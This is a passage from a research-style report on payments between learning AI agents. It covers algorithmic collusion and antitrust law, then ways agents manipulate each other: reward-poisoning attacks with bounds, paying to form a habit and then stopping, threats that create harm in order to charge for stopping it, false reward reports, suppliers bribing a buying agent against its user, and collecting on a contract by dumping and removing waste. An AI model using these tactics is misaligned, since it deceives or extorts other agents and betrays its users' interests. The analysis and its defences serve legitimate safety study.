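These payments go to whoever orders the transactions, so they resemble bribes to an auctioneer more than payments between bidders. The gain is also divided differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A kept almost all of it because no one else was offering B money. Here the traders compete for a single operator's favour, so they have to pass on most of their revenue, sometimes 90% or more.

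Recent experiments on algorithmic collusion mostly concern agents that can't pay each other. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports simulations in which two standard no-regret algorithms set prices for a million rounds and settled on the competitive price, although no-regret learning could in theory sustain higher ones. Language models may collude more readily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three patient language-model agents kept prices 36% above the competitive level, but the margin fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five. If payments work in these markets as they do in the auctions, they could matter most where agents would otherwise compete, but the experiments don't test this.

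Whether coordination between competitors is illegal depends mostly on whether they agreed to it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that coordination without communication is generally lawful, and that the algorithmic pricing cases in US courts so far have involved something closer to an agreement. A payment between competitors leaves a record and would probably be easier to challenge than prices that rise together. But it is less clear who has agreed to what when one user sets a payment policy and another user's algorithm learns to respond.

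*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes treating high prices as illegal collusion if the designers coordinated the settings of their algorithms. It argues that algorithms whose designers compete will set prices close to the competitive level. Payments between agents make this test less reliable. In the second-price auction, A's user sets A's policy alone and B's user changes nothing, yet the seller still ends up with no revenue.

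Recent enforcement has concentrated on shared software and data. TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*, a law firm's briefing, describes a British investigation, announced in March 2026, into whether three hotel chains shared sensitive information through a pricing tool. FBT Gibbons' *When the Gatekeeper Picks the Agent, Competition Breaks Before It Begins*, another firm's commentary, reports that California now treats the coercive use of common pricing algorithms as unlawful in itself. In July 2026 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, addressed a risk closer to that of payments between agents. Its *AI agents* relays a warning from companies and other bodies the authority consulted that collusion could arise if AI agents take part in price negotiations. The authority prefers to rely on existing law for now.

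Regulators could also check the algorithms' behaviour directly. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops an audit that uses a form of regret, calculated from a seller's pricing data, to measure how far the seller is from competing. If B's agent keeps its price high because A pays it to, the audit should find regret when it counts only B's market profits, but not when it also counts the payment as income. A similar check on the second-price auction would find no regret, whether or not it counted the payments. With A bidding 10 and B bidding zero, neither could have earned more by changing its own bid.

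## How can payments be used to manipulate a learning agent?

The seller in the auctions lost money without anyone paying it, but payments can also harm the agent that receives them. A learning agent is easier to harm this way than someone with settled preferences.

Paying a learning agent to clean a river makes it more likely to clean in later episodes, even before anyone has offered to pay for them, because the agent learns from the payment that cleaning is worthwhile. A person paid for the same work would dislike it just as much the next day and want the same wage. The payer has therefore changed what the agent will choose, and the agent usually keeps no record of what it would have preferred without the payment.

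Agents also cannot refuse gifts or learned incentives. To stop payers from exploiting this, Yang and colleagues suggest drawing on research into reward tampering, which is interference with the process that produces an agent's reward.

### What separates manipulation from trade?

*Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviews methods that let agents change each other's rewards. It adopts a definition of deception as false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, including hiding one's true intentions. This definition covers a payer that lies about future payments, but it fits less well when a payer openly rewards a harmful act, because a payment is not a statement that could be false.

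Other tests are whether the affected agent ends up worse off and whether it would have agreed if it had known the other agent's whole plan. The table applies them to four cases.

| Case | Environment reward without payments | Environment reward with payments | After transfers | Would the affected agent have agreed? | Was it misled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room contract that pays the agent at the lever 4 | 0 | −1 | 3 | Yes | No |
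| Prisoner's Dilemma, payment of 1.01 for cooperating with a defector | −2 | −3 | −1.99 | Yes, if it can keep the payment | No |
| One-sided Escape Room, payments that shrink over time | 0 | About −1 | Below 0 | No | Early payments were a poor guide to later ones |
| An agent pays 2 to avoid a threatened loss of 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Only once the threat exists | No |

The fair way to judge whether payments manipulated an agent is to compare what it gets with what it would have had if the other agent could not make or demand payments. A lower environment reward doesn't prove manipulation, because an honest payment can compensate the agent for the loss. Agreement is a better test, but a victim of extortion also agrees to pay. Manipulation by this standard doesn't require intent. For example, the payer in the one-sided Escape Room only followed a gradient.

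### How much control can a payer buy?

In a reward-poisoning attack, studied in computer security, an attacker changes a learner's rewards so that it learns a policy the attacker has chosen. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attacker that finds the smallest change to the reward function that makes its chosen policy uniquely optimal. A learner that treats the altered rewards as the true ones adopts that policy.

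Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, prove how large the changes must be when the victim is a Q-learner. Their attacker can add or subtract up to Δ at each step. Suppose it wants to change the learner's choice in a single state, where its preferred action is worth *g* less to the learner than the best one. With a discount factor of γ, the attack fails if

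$$\Delta < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}$$

and can succeed if

$$\Delta > \frac{(1+\gamma)\,g}{2}$$

If *g* is 1 and γ is 0.99, these limits are 0.005 and 0.995, and the two results don't settle what happens between them. A cap on payments that guarantees safety would therefore have to be tiny. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a payment must exceed 1 to make cooperation worthwhile, so a cap of 0.005 would rule out honest payments too. A cap loose enough to allow honest payments would also allow manipulative ones, because a payment of 1.01 makes cooperation worthwhile whether the partner paying it cooperates or defects.

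Limits on total payments work better against some payers than others. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study attacks whose total cost grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The attacker changes the reward only when the learner deviates from the behaviour the attacker wants. As the learner deviates less often, the cost per episode falls towards zero.

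A payer that can only add reward has to pay in every round where the agent complies, whereas an attacker that can subtract reward has to act only when the agent deviates. Suppose the gap is 1 and the agent deviates in 1,000 of a million rounds. Subtracting 1.01 for each deviation changes rewards by 1,010 in total, while adding 1.01 in each of the other 999,000 rounds takes about a million. Banning fines therefore makes lasting control much more expensive, but it would also ban the contract in which a fine of 1.5 makes both agents cooperate without anyone paying it.

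In some tasks, an attacker can't manipulate the learner with only small total changes to the reward. Suppose a learner assumes its reward is proportional to the number of apples it picks, and an attacker wants it to pick one instead of two without changing the reward for one. If the reward for one apple is positive, the learner will always estimate that two are worth twice as much. It would also have trouble learning from an honest payment for restraint in Harvest.

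Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found that their test distinguished easy from difficult targets in simplified representations of standard reinforcement-learning tasks. They caution that the guarantee may not hold for the original tasks.

Hiding a learner's value estimates may also help protect it. Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker that watches these estimates can succeed in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states, if it targets few states and no cap constrains it. Their bound for attacks that ignore the estimates grows exponentially. But hiding what an agent has learned also makes useful incentives harder to calculate, and the decentralised version of LIO, which has to infer the recipient's policy, learned more slowly. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers an attacker that initially knows neither the task nor the learners, but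 meets many learners in turn.

Unlike ordinary payers, these attackers intercept rewards before they reach the learner and can usually lower them as well as raise them. The results therefore show how vulnerable learners are, but not how much a typical payer can achieve.

### Paying for a habit and then stopping

A payer that can only add reward can save money by stopping once the recipient has learned. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, prove that this is sometimes the payer's best plan. Their recipient favours whichever action has the best cumulative record, as multiplicative weights does. In their example, it chooses how hard to work on a project:

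| Effort | Cost to the recipient | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Some | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

A success is worth 1 to the payer, which can pay only for successes. Suppose the game lasts 1,200 rounds, and for the first 600 the payer offers slightly more than 2/3 per success. The recipient makes a full effort and earns about 1/6 per round. Partial effort would have earned about the same, so after 600 rounds the recipient's record for each action totals about 100.

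The payer then stops paying. Full effort loses 1/2 per round, so its total payoff soon falls below that of some effort. Some effort loses only 1/6 per round, so its total stays above zero for another 600 rounds, and the recipient keeps choosing it, working unpaid until the end.

The payer gets about 500 in total, 200 from the first half and 300 from the second, compared with 400 from the best fixed contract. The recipient ends up with about 0. It would have earned 200 from a fixed payment of 2/3, but nothing from a fixed payment of 1/3, which would have been just as profitable for the payer as 2/3.

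The recipient has no regret by the usual measure, because no single level of effort would have earned it more than 0 over the whole game. Swap regret is a stricter measure of what an agent could have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. Here, replacing "some" with "none" would have saved the recipient 100. A learner that keeps its swap regret low would soon stop working for free, and Guruganesh and colleagues note that changing the offers over time cannot beat the best fixed contract against such a learner.

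In some problems, this protection leaves both sides earning less than they would if the recipient used the simpler algorithm, because the early payments can encourage work that no fixed contract would make profitable. Uncertainty about the length of the game also helps the recipient. The payer has to time the switch, so even mild uncertainty greatly reduces what the payer can gain.

Experiments have shown this kind of manipulation only by accident. In the one-sided Escape Room, LIO's payments fell below the penalty for moving, but the recipient kept going to the lever. A contract that fixed later payments in advance would have prevented the drop, but it would also stop an honest payer from correcting a payment that was too high.

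### Creating a harm and charging to stop it

A recipient can also manipulate a payer. In the example of the two firms on a river, both firms benefited from any payment between 8 and 16 for cutting output from 10 units to 6.

Now suppose the upstream firm commits to producing 14 units unless the downstream firm pays. Producing 14 would lower its profit from 50 to 42 and raise the harm from 40 to 56. Cutting production to 6 units would then save the downstream firm 32, so the upstream firm can demand up to 32. Without payments, the upstream firm would produce 10 units, so any payment above 16 leaves the downstream firm worse off than if payments were impossible.

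The threat isn't credible by itself, because after a refusal the upstream firm would earn more by producing 10 units than 14. The firm can make the threat credible by promising to pay a third party 9 if it produces fewer than 14 after a refusal. Producing 10 would then earn it 50 − 9 = 41, less than the 42 it would earn by producing 14. A firm could also overproduce until a learning payer discovered that paying helps, though it would give up 8 per round until then.

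The right to refuse gives an agent little protection here, because it guarantees only what the agent would get without a contract, and the threat makes that outcome worse. In the theorem about a single proposer, the proposer can take one more unit for itself for each unit by which it can lower another agent's payoff from refusing beforehand. Environmental welfare can still reach its maximum, so a study that reported only total welfare would miss the extortion. This is an argument from the payoffs, not an experimental finding.

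The downstream firm could base its offer on how much the other firm produced before payments were possible. It would then offer at most 16, but a firm that expected this rule would start polluting early. A stricter rule would ban all payments for refraining from harm. The two firms would then lose the 8 they gain together from the honest cut in output, and agents in Harvest could no longer pay one another to leave apples on the trees.

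### Pretending that help is expensive or that one is helpless

The upstream firm could also exaggerate what it loses by cutting output. It needs only 8, but if it rejects every offer below 15, a payer that searches for the lowest acceptable price will settle on 15. Their combined payoff is the same at any price they agree on. But if the upstream firm demands 17, the downstream firm refuses and they lose the joint gain of 8.

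A fixed, take-it-or-leave-it price removes the reward for pretending to lose more. At a price of 10, a firm that loses 8 by cutting output accepts, but a firm that really loses 12 refuses, which wastes a possible gain of 4.

An agent can also exploit schemes that compensate the worse-off agent by pretending to be worse off than it is. In DRIVE, reward moves to a neighbour whose average reward is lower than the reward value it was sent. When two agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both have a reward of −1 and the honest reply is 0. If one agent falsely claims an average of −3, its reply is −2, which lowers its partner's reward to −3 and raises its own to 1.

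An agent can use payments to manipulate another agent without lying. Suppose one agent picks an apple at every step while the other does nothing and earns an average reward of 0. If only the picker sends its reward, the idle agent truthfully replies with −1. The picker's altered reward drops from 1 to 0, and the idle agent's rises from 0 to 1. An agent that tried to pick apples and failed would produce the same numbers, so checking that reports are true would not reveal that the agent was idle on purpose.

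*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* analyzes such cheating theoretically. Because only the worst reply counts, a single agent that lies in its reply can get an innocent agent punished.

Averaging the replies would reduce the damage from lies. With five neighbours, one false reply of −2 would become −0.4 if the others replied with 0. But averaging would also weaken honest replies, so one victim's −3 would become −0.6. A defector with a reward of 0 would then end up with −0.6, which is better than the −1 it gets by cooperating. The paper suggests random audits as another possibility.

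There is some experimental evidence that cheating does damage, since cooperation in Coin fell when one agent broke the MATE protocol.

### Paying an agent to act against its user

An agent's user may care only about the original task, so a payment that changes the agent's reward can turn it against the user's interests. Suppose a buying agent learns from a reward equal to minus the price it pays. One supplier charges 10. Another charges 12 but adds 2.5 to the agent's reward for choosing it. The agent now prefers the second supplier, since −12 + 2.5 = −9.5 is better than −10, and the user pays 2 more.

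This is an ordinary discount if the 2.5 is money that reaches the user, but if it is only a number in the agent's training signal, the user pays 2 more and gets nothing in return. The supplier might not lose anything, because learned incentives often take almost nothing from the payer.

Payments have been used to manipulate learning agents in experiments. In one, a LIO agent paid an ordinary learner to cooperate with a defector, which left the learner with an environment reward of −3, below the −2 of mutual defection. In Coin, large MATE tokens served as bribes. Chelărescu's review describes a similar but untested danger in Harvest, where an agent with unlimited gifts could reward others for exploring less and keep most of the apples.

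A direct defence is to keep the payments an agent receives separate from its task reward. An agent that ignores every payment for an action that lowers its immediate environment reward will reject bribes. But it will also never cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperating always lowers that reward by 1.

Under a better rule, the agent compares whole outcomes and accepts payments only if its environment return is at least as high as it would be without them. It would then accept payments that lead to mutual cooperation, where it gets −1 instead of −2, and reject payments that lead to it being exploited. However, the agent has to learn what it would earn without payments. If it does so by playing some rounds without them, and both agents defect in those rounds, the pair loses a total of 2 per round compared with mutual cooperation.

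This rule would also reject the useful payment in the Escape Room, because the agent at the lever gets −1 instead of 0. The pair would lose a joint return of 9. An exception makes sense if the user receives something valuable in return, such as money.

Chelărescu proposes letting agents reject incentives based on the giver's reputation. However, a malicious agent could behave well until others trusted it, and an honest newcomer would have no track record. Two newcomers that rejected each other's payments in the Prisoner's Dilemma would stay at a total payoff of −4 instead of reaching −2.

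The review also discusses punishing agents that gain an unfair advantage. Such punishment requires distinguishing deception from honest success. Unequal rewards are poor evidence of deception because useful divisions of labour can also produce them, as in the Escape Room.

Users could look for bribes in a public record of transfers. In the example of the two suppliers, the record would show that the more expensive one had paid the buying agent. It would also show honest agents' prices to their rivals, which could discourage some from trading.

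### Meeting a contract's condition without the result

A contract pays for something the program can measure, which may differ from what the payer wants. Suppose agents in a version of Cleanup can add waste as well as remove it, and a contract pays them 0.2 for each piece they remove. An agent could dump five pieces, remove them and collect 1 unit, the value of an apple, while leaving the river no cleaner than before.

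Learned incentives can develop a similar fault. In Cleanup, LIO's payer began to reward a scripted partner for missing the waste. But the partner couldn't learn, so the test doesn't show that a recipient would discover and exploit the mistake.

Paying for a verified outcome, such as a clean river, removes the reward for dumping waste and then cleaning it up, but it can also make honest work too expensive to pay for. In the earlier example with hidden cleaning, a bonus that depended only on the state of the river would have cost the proposer so much that it offered nothing. The pair therefore missed out on a net gain of 0.6 unless the cleaner could afford to pay up front.

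Random checks are another option. If an audit catches one fake cleaning in ten, the fine has to exceed 9 to outweigh a profit of 1 on each of the other nine. An honest cleaner might refuse such a contract if the audit sometimes made mistakes.

### Committing before anyone else can respond

Some manipulation depends on who commits first. Blockchains allow such commitments through smart contracts, programs that nobody can change once they are running. *Game theory on the blockchain* (2021) proves that, in a two-player game, giving one player a smart contract is equivalent to making it a Stackelberg leader, a player that commits to a strategy before the other responds. If both players can use contracts, the first to commit can also make its strategy depend on the other's.

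*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) shows how much a leader can gain. A buyer wants an item worth 1 and passes several sellers in turn. Each step of waiting multiplies the buyer's benefit by *d*. If *d* is 0.9, competition limits the first seller's price to 0.1, because the buyer keeps 0.9 at that price and could get the same benefit by waiting for a free item from the second seller.

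The first seller can remove this competition with a contract that depends on the other sellers' contracts. It commits to undercut any seller that refuses to set an even higher price. The others then commit to very high prices, and the first seller can charge the full 1, leaving the buyer with nothing. The first seller can collect the money as a direct side payment, avoiding the fees and losses of a sandwich attack.

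Landis and Schwartzbach prove this for players that reason perfectly and do not test it on learning agents. They thought the attack impractical on 2024 blockchains, partly because smart contracts could use only a limited set of instructions, but warned that more capable systems might allow it. Learning agents that adapt to whatever payoffs a leader leaves them could be easy to exploit.

Public records make this attack easier, because the first seller's contract needs access to the terms of the others. One defence is to ban contracts that depend on other contracts. But agents also use such contracts to cooperate safely, for example by committing to cooperate only if the other agent makes the same commitment. Without that condition, an agent that commits first in the Prisoner's Dilemma risks cooperating alone and getting a payoff of −3.
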